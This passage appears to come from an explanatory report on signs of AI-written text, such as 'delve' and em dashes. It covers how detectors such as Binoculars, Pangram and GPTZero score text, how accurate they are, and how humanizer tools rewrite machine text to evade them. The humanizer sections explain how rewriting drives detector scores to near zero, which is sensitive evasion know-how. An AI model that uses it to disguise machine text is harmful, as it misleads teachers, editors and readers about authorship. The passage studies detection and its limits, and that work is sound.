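Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words month by month in about 1.3 million abstracts from the preprint server arXiv. They found that "delve", "intricate" and several other words became less common from April 2024, soon after researchers identified them as words ChatGPT overuses. Another group had attributed the decline to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released that May. Geng and Trotta object that a new model would have taken longer to affect the abstracts, and argue that authors were removing the words themselves.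 The word "significant", which ChatGPT also overuses, kept becoming more common, probably because it is too ordinary to look suspicious.

Their argument is persuasive for the first months of the decline, but later the models changed too. Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026), in *Beyond Via*, had models from several companies revise the same abstracts and found that newer models had largely stopped using "delve" and "intricate".

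Published articles followed after a delay. In *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, Thelwall and Kousha (2026) searched 1.25 million articles published by MDPI for 80 words and phrases. The table gives the percentage of articles that contain each word at least once.

| Word | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| delve | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
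| showcasing | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| intricate | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.2 | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| underscores | 0.8 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 15.6 | 22.8 |
| enhance | 28.1 | 29.2 | 37.1 | 52.1 | 65.3 |

The share of articles containing "delve" fell by more than half from 2024 to 2025 but was still about four times its 2021 level. If models caused the whole increase, they account for about 90 percent of the articles with "delve" in 2024 and 78 percent in 2025, so the word became weaker evidence of AI writing but was still useful.

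Use of "underscores" kept rising after researchers listed it with "delve" as a sign of AI-written text in 2024. This counts against the idea that a sign disappears once it is exposed. Perhaps few authors read those lists, and a word declines only if it becomes a joke.

Most tells have not faded. Only 30 of Thelwall and Kousha's 80 terms became less common in 2025. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked 14,484 words in 2.5 million papers and found 796 that surged after 2022, compared with 71 that rose and then dropped. "Delve" led the second group. The drop was steepest in computer science, where authors are most likely to know how models write.

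A rise followed by a quick fall is still unusual in academic style. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) examined the 100 words whose use changed most in computer science abstracts in each of nine three-year periods, and reports that far more style words followed this pattern in 2022–2025 than in any earlier period. The analysis cannot separate the effect of authors avoiding these words from the effect of changes in the models.

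None of these studies measures how long a sign lasts, which would require knowing when it started and stopped distinguishing machine text from human text. The counts for "delve" provide a rough history. Its use in preprint abstracts peaked about fifteen months after ChatGPT's release and began to fall within weeks of the word receiving public attention. The remaining use was still informative more than a year later.

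### The em dash, and what developers changed

The first complaints about em dashes are harder to date. Freeburg places them loosely in the period after late 2022 and describes thousands of online threads that call the dash a "dead giveaway" or mock it. In documents, em dashes became more common later than "delve" did. Czuma (2026), in *em—ergence of the em—dash*, examined the discussion sections of nearly 70,000 medical preprints. About 4 percent contained an em dash through 2023, 8.0 percent in 2024 and 20.3 percent in 2025. The dash barely increased in acknowledgments and data statements, which authors have less reason to polish with a model, so a change in the server's software probably did not cause the rise.

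Press releases from members of the US Congress show a similar pattern. Czuma (2026), in *the em—dash em—beds in Congress*, counted em dashes without spaces around them, a form that American press style discourages. About 13 percent of releases had one in 2021–2023, compared with 24.8 percent in 2025. Czuma calls the result exploratory because a check planned in advance failed. Too many releases still had a dash near the start after software removed their standard headers. Later checks suggest that these dashes don't explain the rise. A new Congress took office in January 2025, but the rate nearly doubled that year even among the 224 offices present throughout the study. New staff in those offices could still explain the increase.

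Use of the em dash rose sharply two years after ChatGPT's release. Czuma's explanation is that people were using models more, but the models may also have changed. In Freeburg's essays, GPT-4o used 4.1 em dashes per 1,000 words, close to the average of 3.2 in eight published human essays. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, used 10.6. GPT-4.1 cannot fully explain the increase, however, because the congressional rise was under way by the first quarter of 2025.

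On 14 November 2025, OpenAI announced its first fix for em dashes. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post reproduced by Digital Trends that ChatGPT would finally obey a custom instruction not to use them. heise online quotes the company's confirmation that the fix works only for users who give that instruction, so the default output did not change. According to Gizmodo, some users replied that they were still getting em dashes.

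The default output did change in a later model. In February and March 2026, Freeburg found that GPT-5.4 used only 1.4 em dashes per 1,000 words in essays when the prompt gave no instructions about style, and none when the prompt banned them. GPT-4.1 still used 3.9 per 1,000 words under the same ban. The decline fits *The Economist*'s finding that ChatGPT uses fewer em dashes than human writers. Freeburg takes the decline as a sign that OpenAI had addressed the habit, but GPT-5.4's essays also contained no Markdown, so it may be part of a broader change in style.

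Em dashes have not yet clearly declined in documents. In the medical preprints Czuma studied, the share with an em dash was 23.5 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and 20.9 percent in the first four months of 2026, which is a plateau or at most the beginning of a fall. Many people use older models, and preprints can take months to write.

Developers can also change the ratings that models learn from. Juzek and Ward compare a model before and after post-training, which produces a list of overused words almost automatically. They suggest that developers could then recruit a wider range of raters or rebalance the ratings before training. Telling a model to avoid certain words is less thorough. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o mini not to use "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing", the words became rarer but did not disappear.

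### What lasts and what replaces it

Rare, conspicuous words have faded fastest as signs of AI writing, while common words have lasted much longer. Some of the most durable signs are words that models underuse. Bekkerman and colleagues found that "good" and "happen" had declined since 2022, and Geng and colleagues report the same for "the" and "of" in abstracts. Few authors would think to add "of" to a sentence to avoid suspicion. However, such words reveal little about a single essay.

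New signs have also appeared. When Geng and colleagues had models write titles for existing abstracts, newer models such as GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's often used "via" and "beyond". In 2025, both words began to appear in real titles more often than expected. Other signs have reversed. The word "together" would now mislead a reader who learned the signs in 2023. It became much rarer in abstracts and then rapidly more common, apparently because older models used it rarely and newer ones use it often.

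Some newer models may also leave fewer stylistic signs when they edit text. In the same tests, their revisions generally kept more of the original wording than those of older models. Geng and colleagues note that this may only mean the newer models changed less.

There is much less evidence about sentence patterns. According to counts by Bestvater and colleagues, "it's not just X, it's Y" was still spreading on the web in early 2026, after "delve" had peaked. But those counts cannot show whether the newest models still favour the construction. There are no comparable yearly counts for plot and document structure. A plausible guess is that these deeper habits will last longer, since an author can delete "delve" in a second but has to rethink a story to change its plot.

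### How people change their own writing

People also pick up words from what they read. Juzek and Ward argue that models may be influencing the language even of people who never use them, and cite Hiromu Yakura and colleagues (2024), who report evidence of such influence on human speech. Speech is useful evidence because people can't have ChatGPT write a live conversation in advance. A prepared talk is less conclusive, since the speaker may be reading a script that a model wrote.

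Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that, in written text, it is hard to tell whether people have adopted the models' style or are using models to write. A congressional aide may use more em dashes because a model drafts the press releases, or because the aide has picked up the habit from other offices' releases. Since the 21 words were already becoming more common, some of the people who now write "underscore" might have come to it anyway. Juzek and Ward suggest that models may be speeding up an ordinary change between generations, since the people who rate the models' output tend to be young.

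Other writers have a reason to move in the opposite direction. Miranda could avoid suspicion by giving up em dashes, even where they improve his sentences. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* analyses this incentive with a mathematical model in which each writer decides how much work to give to a language model and how much to disguise the result. In that setting, a detector never increases the feature it looks for, but it can make the writing worse. An author whose arguments improved with a language model's help may use it less and submit weaker arguments with fewer "delves". And because machine text is usually polished, a writer can gain by adding typos, which some software now does automatically. The paper's proofs concern writers' incentives and don't estimate how many writers act on them.

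A stylistic sign weakens when people adopt it in their own writing and when they remove it from machine-written text. Suppose a word appears in 20 percent of essays by models and 1 percent of essays by students. Finding the word then makes the odds that a model wrote the essay 20 times higher. If students pick up the word and use it in 4 percent of their own essays, the factor drops to 5. If instead students who hand in machine-written essays delete the word from most of them, so that only 5 percent still contain it, the factor also drops to 5, and a teacher who relies on the word misses 95 of every 100 machine-written essays. If both happen, the factor is 1.25 and the word is nearly useless as evidence.

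The effect is different when students who write their own essays avoid the word. If its share in their essays falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, while 5 percent of machine-written essays still contain it, the word is 10 times as common in the machine-written ones. Most machine-written essays still don't contain it, but it is now stronger evidence against an honest student who uses it without knowing that it is suspicious. A misspelling, by contrast, is evidence of a human author only as long as people who submit machine text don't add typos deliberately.

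## How detectors turn style into a score

A detector computes a score from every token of a text, not just from telltale words like "delve", and flags the text if the score passes a threshold. Statistical detectors base the score on how well a language model predicts the text. Trained classifiers, such as Pangram and GPTZero, learn the difference between human and machine text from millions of labelled examples.

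### Perplexity

The simplest statistical detector runs a language model over a text and records the probability that the model gives each token. Perplexity summarises these probabilities:

perplexity = 1 / (geometric mean of the token probabilities)

If a text has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, their geometric mean is 0.25 and the perplexity is 4. Choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step would give the same perplexity. Researchers usually work with the natural logarithm of the perplexity, here 1.39.

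Low perplexity, which means that a language model assigns a text high probability, suggests machine text. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) explains that developers train models to minimise log-perplexity on their training text, so the models' own output tends to have low perplexity for them. The original GPTZero combined perplexity with "burstiness", which is how much perplexity varies within a text, according to Emi and Spero's *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024).

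Perplexity alone can mislead in both directions. Human text can have low perplexity if it is in the models' training text, and Emi and Spero, who work for Pangram, give the Declaration of Independence as an example. Machine text can have high perplexity if the request was unusual. *DACTYL* (2025) discusses a well-known example in which a user asks for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The detector scores the answer without the request, so the combination of words looks very unlikely.

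### Probability curvature

DetectGPT, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares a text with slightly altered versions of itself. One model replaces a few words at a time to make, say, 100 variants. Another model computes the log probability of the original and of each variant. The detector then subtracts the variants' average log probability from the original's. As *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) explains, a text that is more likely than its variants counts as machine-written.

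Suppose a chatbot's paragraph has a log probability of −210 and its variants average −222, while a student's paragraph has −260 and its variants average −262. The differences are 12 and 2, so a threshold of 5 would flag only the chatbot's paragraph. The term "curvature" comes from picturing log probability as the height of a landscape in which similar wordings are close together. Machine text tends to be near the top of a hill, where almost any change lowers the log probability, while human text is more often on a slope, where a change can raise or lower it.

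Scoring 100 variants of every text is slow. Fast-DetectGPT instead considers which other tokens could have appeared at each position, and a model provides all those probabilities in a single pass. The score is:

(log probability of the text − average log probability of random choices) / standard deviation of the log probability of random choices

Suppose that at each of 100 positions, the model gives one token a probability of 0.5 and two others 0.25 each. Choosing tokens at random with these probabilities would pick the most likely one at 50 positions on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A text that has the most likely token at 50 positions scores 0, and one that has it at 65, three standard deviations above average, scores 3. Post-training probably helps this method because it narrows an assistant's choices, so the most likely tokens appear more often in its output.

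### The Binoculars ratio

Binoculars, the method that Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues proposed in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, corrects for unusual subjects. It divides a text's log-perplexity by an estimate of how surprising a model's own choices would be in the same context. The estimate requires two similar models, such as Falcon-7B and its post-trained version.

Suppose that after "On Saturday we", the first model gives "went" and "had" probabilities of 0.5 each, while the second gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The second model's surprise is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 at "went" and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 at "had". Weighted by the first model's probabilities, the average is 0.92. The mean of such values over all positions is the log cross-perplexity, and:

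Binoculars score = log-perplexity / log cross-perplexity

A low score indicates machine text, though some researchers reverse the sign so that a high score does. The table shows the calculation for three texts, using invented numbers.

| Text | Log-perplexity | Log cross-perplexity | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student's essay about a school trip | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
| Chatbot's essay about a school trip | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.75 |
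| Chatbot's story about the capybara | 2.7 | 3.6 | 0.75 |

The capybara story's strange subject makes the next token harder for both models to predict. This raises the story's perplexity, which alone would make it look more human than the student's essay, but it also raises the denominator. A threshold of 0.9 on the ratio sorts all three texts correctly.

### How trained classifiers learn

To train a classifier, developers collect human and machine texts and adjust a neural network until it gives numbers near 1 for the machine texts and near 0 for the human ones. The network can learn any difference between the two sets, including differences unrelated to who wrote the texts. If all the machine texts had titles and none of the human texts did, the network might give a high score to any text with a title.

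Pangram reduces this risk by pairing texts. Emi and Spero began with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, before machine text was common. For each human text they used in training, they had a model write a "mirror" of similar length on the same subject. To mirror a restaurant review, for example, they gave the model the restaurant's name, the star rating and a word count. To mirror an essay, they had a model suggest a title for it and then write a new essay with that title. They also removed giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay".

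Adding random pairs soon stopped helping. Accuracy levelled off at about 40,000 examples per type of text, probably because most pairs were too easy for the network to learn anything new from them. Emi and Spero therefore searched for difficult human texts, a method known as hard negative mining:

1. Train a network on an initial set of pairs.
2. Run it on the large pool of human documents and find those it wrongly flags.
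3. Add a sample of these to the training set, each with a new mirror.
4. Train again, and repeat until the network stops improving.

The company reports that this reduced the false positive rate from 2.29 to 0.02 percent on human documents it had kept out of training. False positives were more common on unfamiliar types of text. A version trained without emails wrongly flagged 0.8 percent of the emails in a large collection from the energy company Enron, 40 times the overall rate.

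GPTZero replaced perplexity and burstiness with a trained classifier in autumn 2023. In *GPTZero*, Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe a training database of about 28 million documents, more than half of them news articles. Users can dispute a verdict, and the company uses these disputes to decide what kinds of text to collect next.

GPTZero sorts documents into human, AI and mixed. Adam and colleagues, most of whom work for the company, argue that a score of 50 percent from a detector with two classes is ambiguous. It could mean that a model certainly wrote half the text, or that there is an even chance that a model wrote all of it.

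### Choosing the threshold

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compare two ways to choose a threshold. One is to maximise the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. The other, which they call a policy cap, starts from the highest false positive rate an institution will accept. A school that accepts at most 5 false flags per 1,000 human essays would run the detector on essays known to be human and choose the lowest threshold that meets the limit. It could then compare how much machine text different detectors catch under the same cap. In their tests, only Pangram met this cap of 0.5 percent without missing much more machine text.

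The first method gave Pangram a threshold of 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. Pangram would therefore flag a review with a score of 0.5 but not a novel with the same score. Some of this difference may be accidental, because if nearly all scores are close to 0 or 1, many thresholds between them work about equally well. A score of 0.98 does not mean there is a 98 percent chance that a model wrote the text.

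### Accuracy on unaltered machine text

Jabarian and Imas, of the University of Chicago, tested detectors on 1,992 human passages from six genres and the same number of passages from each of four models. They chose thresholds using the same passages, so their results show the detectors at their best. Adam and colleagues tested GPTZero against its competitors on five genres. For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame had a model write new abstracts for 642 published papers from the papers' text. They applied a threshold of 0.5 to both detectors and measured false positives on 306 original abstracts from 2013–2015. Pangram gave them access to its software.

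The table shows true positive rates, followed by false positive rates. The ranges cover different genres, models or periods.

| Who ran the test | Models that wrote the text | Pangram | GPTZero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Chicago, 2025 | GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98–100%; 0–0.8% | 93–100%; 0–2.4% |
| GPTZero, 2026 | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 Fast | 87–100%; 0–0.2% | 97–100%; 0–0.4% |
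| University of Notre Dame, 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | 97%; 0% | 84–85%; 0% |

GPTZero and Pangram both rarely flagged human text, but the share of machine text they missed varied between tests. GPTZero missed less than 1 percent of machine-written abstracts in its own test and about 15 percent at Notre Dame. The company may have produced its test texts in much the same way as its training texts, which would make the test easier for its detector. Pangram did worst in GPTZero's test, where it missed 13 percent of the abstracts, compared with 3 percent at Notre Dame.

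Different thresholds may explain another disagreement. Pangram missed 11 percent of machine-written product reviews in GPTZero's test (Adam and colleagues) but at most 0.5 percent of machine-written Amazon reviews in the Chicago test (Jabarian and Imas). GPTZero's test used the verdict that Pangram shows its customers, whereas the Chicago test used a threshold of 0.008 for the Amazon reviews, which made Pangram much more likely to flag them.

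GPTZero objects in *AI Detection* that outside researchers often don't state which version of a detector they tested. The objection is reasonable, because an old result may not apply to the current product, but it applies to good results too. The newest models in these three tests date from the end of 2025. Trained classifiers become outdated. In the Chicago test, an open classifier trained on GPT-2's output wrongly flagged 31 to 78 percent of the human passages, depending on the genre.

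Statistical detectors have done much worse on text from recent models. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, Adam and colleagues found that Binoculars caught 42 percent of machine-written essays, 22 percent of creative writing, and less than 2 percent of abstracts, paper reviews and product reviews. Fast-DetectGPT's best result was 33 percent, on essays. Adam and colleagues attribute the poor results to the older open models that these detectors use for scoring. They also ran Binoculars with Llama 2 instead of its usual Falcon models, which may have affected the results.

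In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested the detector Binoculars at its strict threshold on 30 articles by GPT-4o and 30 by o1-pro, a later OpenAI model. It caught 97 percent of the GPT-4o articles and 10 percent of the o1-pro articles.

### Human text that a model has edited

Statistical detectors can still do well on text from small open models, but not when the model rewrote a person's text. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, started with 1,800 news articles, stories and web texts written by people. Four small open models each wrote a new text on the same topic as the original, rewrote that new text, and rewrote the human original. The table shows what share of each kind of text the detectors caught at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

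| Text | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine text | 91.2% | 93.5% |
| Machine text, rewritten by the same model | 78.3% | 83.0% |
| Human text, rewritten by a model | 30.8% | 15.1% |

The models were told to keep the meaning but change the wording and sentence structure wherever possible, so they probably chose much of the wording in the last row too. Rewriting alone does not explain the low detection rates, because the detectors still caught about 80 percent of the rewritten machine text. A likely explanation is that the models had to express a person's facts and ideas, which are harder to predict than their own. This would be a milder form of the capybara problem, and the Binoculars ratio evidently doesn't correct for it. Perrone and Romano also link the gap in detection rates to how much the models changed each kind of text.

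Even obvious tells may not help these detectors. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) had two 2026 models restyle 38 passages of US government prose. They told the models to begin most sentences with phrases such as "Additionally", hedge claims and end with a tidy summary. In random pairs of one restyled and one human passage, Binoculars rated the restyled passage as more machine-like only 37 percent of the time, and Fast-DetectGPT did so 39 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent. The sample is small, and Wang and colleagues do not know why the detectors did so poorly, but the result illustrates that prose can be full of clichés without having low perplexity.

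Commercial classifiers, which Perrone and Romano did not test, seem to react more strongly to editing. Karr and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of each original abstract. Pangram flagged 64 percent of the edited abstracts from 2013–2015 and 80 percent of those from 2023–2025. GPTZero flagged 38 and 49 percent. Neither had flagged any of the 2013–2015 abstracts before editing, so the editing must have caused those flags. The instructions also asked for prose that sounded more human-like, so the edits went beyond correcting grammar.

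These flags are errors only if the rules allow authors to polish their language with a model. Where the rules allow this, changing the threshold would not solve the problem. When Karr and colleagues raised Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of edited recent abstracts it flagged fell only from 85 to 80 percent.

Reporting editing as a separate category is more promising, and both companies now do this. In GPTZero's own test, the detector put 4,175 of 4,631 polished human texts (90 percent) in the right category. It classified 247 of the others as AI and 205 as human. However, GPTZero's definition of "polished" excludes texts that the model barely changed or almost completely rewrote, which are probably the hardest to classify. Karr and colleagues used a single score from each detector, so their results don't show how well these categories work.

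### Experienced human readers

Some people can match the best detectors. In a preprint that Wikipedia's editors cite, Russell and colleagues paid readers to judge whether each of 300 English nonfiction articles was written by a human or by AI. Half came from American publications such as *National Geographic*, and models wrote the other half using the titles and subtitles of the human articles.

Four readers who did not use language models for writing labeled 57 percent of the machine articles in the first batch and about 52 percent of the human ones as AI-written, though they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. Five readers who often used models for writing did far better and then judged all 300 articles, including some that a model had paraphrased or humanized. Their majority verdict was wrong on one article, and Pangram was the only detector that came close to that accuracy.

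The less experienced readers treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and expected people to write more grammatically than models. The experienced readers recognized words that models overuse, such as "testament", and knew that people make more grammatical errors. They also noticed that people repeat "says", while models often replace it with words such as "notes" and "explains".

Individual readers were less reliable than the group. One of the five took informal language as a sign of a human author and so caught only 17 percent of the unaltered o1-pro articles. Another, who had never used Claude, wrongly flagged 30 percent of the human articles in the batch that included articles by Claude. A teacher reading alone, even one with similar experience, cannot count on a panel's accuracy. The study also used models from 2024, and a reader's knowledge of their style may be outdated.

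Russell and colleagues also turned the experts' explanations into a guide for GPT-4o. The model detected 78 percent of the AI-written articles when given the guide and told to reason first, but it also wrongly flagged 11 percent of the human-written ones.

### Non-native writers and academic fields

In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran several detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, a test of English. The detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 percent of them, according to *GPTZero AI Detector Review for 2026*. This is probably because people with a limited vocabulary use common words and simple sentences, which have low perplexity.

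Newer detectors do much better on the same essays. Emi and Spero report that GPTZero's October 2023 version wrongly flagged 7.7 percent of them, or 1.1 percent if the label "possible AI content" does not count as a flag. Pangram, which had not trained on those essays, flagged none. In two larger collections, it flagged none of 3,907 essays by school students learning English and 0.09 percent of 5,600 by undergraduates at Asian universities. Pangram ran these tests itself, but the improvement is plausible because its training texts include 165,000 by learners of English. *VietBinoculars* (2025) reports that Binoculars is not biased against non-native writers either. The 2023 result is therefore not a good estimate of how often current detectors wrongly flag non-native writing.

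Non-native writers may still face a higher risk if they use a model to translate or polish their work, since classifiers flag much of the text that models have edited. Karr and colleagues did not test translations or compare native and non-native authors, so they could not measure this risk.

The share of abstracts flagged did differ widely between academic fields. Pangram flagged 2 percent of the original chemistry abstracts from 2023–2025 and 27 percent of those in theology. GPTZero flagged 1 and 15 percent. Karr and colleagues note that texts with more long words and academic vocabulary tend to get higher scores. But that correlation includes model-edited abstracts, and neither detector flagged any theology abstract from 2013–2015, so theology's usual vocabulary seems unlikely to explain the difference by itself. Theologians may have used models more than chemists, or their own style may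 have changed.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written. The table shows how often a flag would be right with each of three detectors.

| True positive rate | False positive rate | Machine essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| 90% | 5% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
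| 20% | 1% | 20 | 9 | 69% |

The first and third detectors each wrongly flag nine honest students, but the third finds only 20 of the machine-written essays, so those nine are a larger share of its flags. When a detector misses more machine-written essays, each accusation becomes less reliable and more cheating goes undetected. A detector that works well on ordinary chatbot essays could drop from the first row to the third if students switched to a method it usually misses, such as a good humanizer.

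The same result follows from multiplying odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

Before the check, the odds that an essay is machine-written are 1 to 9. A flag from the first detector multiplies them by 90, which gives 10 to 1, while a flag from the third multiplies them by only 20, which gives about 2.2 to 1. If another detector also flags the essay, the school can multiply the odds again only if the two detectors make mistakes independently, which is doubtful for classifiers trained on similar texts.

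A school rarely knows beforehand what share of its essays are machine-written. If only 10 of the 1,000 essays were, the first detector would flag 9 of them and about 10 human essays, so fewer than half of its flags would be right. The school can get some idea of the share from the number of flags, which would be about 19 in this case instead of 99, but only if the detector's error rates are the same for its own students as they were in the tests.

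## What humanizer tools change, and how far detectors can recover

Humanizers rewrite a model's output so that readers or detectors take it for human writing. Companies advertise them mainly to students, and some to marketers who don't want search engines to recognise machine-written blog posts. *DAMAGE* (Masrour, Emi and Spero, 2025), a study for the detector company Pangram, examined 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools. Some only replaced words with synonyms. Others were language models instructed to write like a person, and these tended to change the draft more, sometimes adding or deleting whole sentences.

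### Detector scores before and after

Karr and colleagues measured how humanizing affects two current detectors. They used four versions of each of 642 published abstracts: the original, two that Gemini 3 Flash edited, and one that it wrote from the paper. They scored all 2,568 texts before and after running them through one commercial humanizer. The table gives the average Pangram scores for the abstracts from 2023–2025, on a scale from 0 (human) to 1 (machine).

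| Version of the abstract | Before humanizing | After humanizing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.155 | 0.033 |
| Edited by Gemini | 0.827 | 0.036 |
| Edited by Gemini, which also had the paper | 0.840 | 0.033 |
| Written by Gemini from the paper | 0.974 | 0.033 |

Nearly all the texts scored 0 after humanizing. The averages come from the 3 or 4 percent that scored close to 1.

Pangram flagged more than 80 percent of the machine versions before they were humanized, and GPTZero flagged about 60 percent. Afterward, each flagged at most 4 percent. So if students may have used this humanizer, the lack of a flag is hardly any evidence that they wrote their own essays.

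The humanizer also lowered the scores of the originals. Pangram flagged 15 percent of the unedited recent abstracts but only 3 percent of their humanized versions. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes an older example, in which Weixin Liang's group had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays that detectors often flagged in 2023. The average false positive rate fell from 61.3 to 11.6 percent. Honest writers who fear a false accusation therefore have a reason to let a machine rewrite their work.

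Karr and colleagues are most concerned that Pangram flagged openly edited abstracts far more often than humanized ones. It flagged 80 percent of the recent abstracts that Gemini had only edited, but about 3 percent of those that Gemini had written and the humanizer had rewritten. Where the rules allow authors to polish their language with a model, those who do so are much more likely to be flagged than those who cheat and use a humanizer to hide it.

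The two detectors also agreed less after humanizing. The rank correlation between their scores, which is 1 if they put the texts in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated, fell from 0.74 to 0.19 for the recent abstracts and from 0.72 to 0.10 for those from 2013–2015. Some of this drop was unavoidable, because nearly all the humanized texts scored 0, which left little to rank. But the detectors' verdicts also agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict, so the few texts each still flagged were probably mostly different ones.

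Humanized abstracts had fewer long words and fewer words from a standard academic vocabulary list. Their lexical diversity, the number of different words divided by the total, fell from 0.70 to 0.61. This moved them closer to human writing, which Shan and colleagues found has a less varied vocabulary than machine text. However, the abstracts also grew from 180 to 229 words on average, and longer texts repeat more words. Detector scores tended to fall most where these features fell most, but the correlations were modest and do not establish that the change in vocabulary caused the lower scores.

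Karr and colleagues also used GPT-5 Nano, a general language model, as a detector. It still flagged 70 to 80 percent of the humanized machine versions, but it also flagged 47 percent of the original abstracts from 2013–2015, so it is useless for accusing anyone.

### The cost in accuracy, grammar and readability

Karr and colleagues did not check whether the humanized abstracts kept their meaning, and at least one became hard to read. Among the recent texts, they highlighted the one whose scores fell most, a machine-written political science abstract. Humanizing lengthened it from 129 to 311 words, with sentences averaging 62 words, and lowered its score from 1 to 0 on both detectors.

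Masrour and colleagues sorted their 19 tools by the quality of the prose. Eight produced fluent text that mostly kept the draft's tone. Four kept the message but made the writing noticeably worse, for example by reducing university-level prose to a middle-school level or by adding about one error of grammar, punctuation or capitalisation per paragraph. The other seven produced poor text, with faults such as typos, invented citations, rows of question marks and nonsensical sentences.

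They also had GPT-4o compare each draft with its humanized version and choose the more fluent one. It chose the humanized version 26 percent of the time for the best group of tools, 15 percent for the middle group and 3 percent for the worst. If humanizing did not affect fluency, the figure would be about 50 percent. The test may exaggerate the damage, because a language model may prefer the style of other language models.

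People seem to be more lenient. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), raters scored machine text that a paraphraser had rewritten. Nearly nine in ten passages got at least 4 out of 5 for grammar, and 70 to 83 percent did for preserving the content.

Content errors are easier to miss than bad grammar because a wrong number can appear in a well-formed sentence. Wang and colleagues looked for such errors in the output of 11 commercial humanizers. They used texts from a public leaderboard that runs the tools each month on a set of 33 machine-written texts, including essays, business emails and news articles. A program listed the numbers, names and quoted phrases in each original text and checked whether they remained in the humanized version. Twenty of the original texts from October 2026 contained at least one number, name or quoted phrase.

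| Kind of detail | Number in the texts | Changed or lost, depending on the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers and dates | 56 | 2 to 13 |
| Names of people and organisations | 23 | 0 to 8 |
| Phrases in quotation marks | 15 | 11 to 15 |

Each tool altered at least one detail in 35 to 65 percent of the 20 texts. Much of this is harmless. Nine of the 15 quoted phrases were things like sample lines for asking a manager for a promotion, which quote nobody, so a tool can reword them without making the text false. The other six were statements by named people in news articles, and rewording those misquotes the speaker. The tools altered numbers or names in 11 to 58 percent of the texts that contained any. With so few texts, each one shifts a tool's result by about 5 percentage points, so the ranges are more informative than any single figure.

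The program also made mistakes, and Wang and colleagues checked it only with AI annotators. In one text, advice to rest two or three days before an event became advice to take it easy the day before. The program missed this change because the number 2 appeared elsewhere in the rewritten text. The true rate of factual errors may therefore be higher or lower than the rate in the table.

Such errors are avoidable. An open humanizer with 12 billion parameters lost less than 3 percent of the numbers and about 1 percent of the names in text based on US government prose. But it reworded at least 12 of 18 quoted phrases, most of them statements by named people, despite instructions to leave quotations alone.

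Across the 11 tools, Wang and colleagues found that those better at evading detectors tended to do more damage to the text, but the correlation could be due to chance. Even the two tools whose output detectors caught most easily altered details in about half of the texts. These errors may be more useful to a teacher or an editor than a detector's score. Anyone can confirm that a source was misquoted or a citation invented, and the author is responsible for the error whether or not a machine introduced it.

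### Retraining on humanized text

Detector companies can respond by adding humanized text to their training data. Masrour and colleagues ran both human and machine-written texts through the more fluent humanizers and labelled each result by who wrote the original, so a human text kept the label "human" even after a machine had rewritten it. This labelling makes the detector less likely to treat traces of the humanizer as a sign of a machine-written draft, so it has to rely on whatever remains of the original text.

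One test compared the retrained detector, DAMAGE, with a baseline version trained without humanized text and with two other detectors. It used student essays, many by learners of English, and machine-written essays that had been rewritten by humanizer tools that produce fluent text.

| Detector | Humanized essays caught at a false positive rate of 5% | Humanized essays caught at the default threshold | Human essays wrongly flagged at the default threshold |
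| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 95.7% | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| DAMAGE | 98.3% | 97.5% | 3.40% |
| GPTZero | 60.0% | 34.5% | 1.47% |
| Binoculars | 28.2% | 29.7% | 5.40% |

Retraining raised the share caught by less than 3 percentage points when DAMAGE and the baseline had the same false positive rate of 5 percent. At the default threshold, the share rose from 73 to 97 percent, but DAMAGE also wrongly flagged over twelve times as many human essays as the baseline. Among 900 honest students, that is about 31 false flags instead of 2. Most of the gain at the default threshold therefore came from flagging more texts of every kind, which the company could have achieved by lowering the baseline's threshold.

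The baseline's results are also the best evidence about unfamiliar tools, because its training data included none of the humanizers. Masrour and colleagues say that DAMAGE handles unseen humanizers, but they give no separate results for tools absent from its training. DAMAGE did catch 93.2 percent of the texts from a humanizer they built to evade it, although that humanizer was trained using tools already in DAMAGE's training data. When the clumsier tools were added to the training data, the false positive rate rose to 6 percent and the detector caught few additional texts.

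### Recovery without retraining

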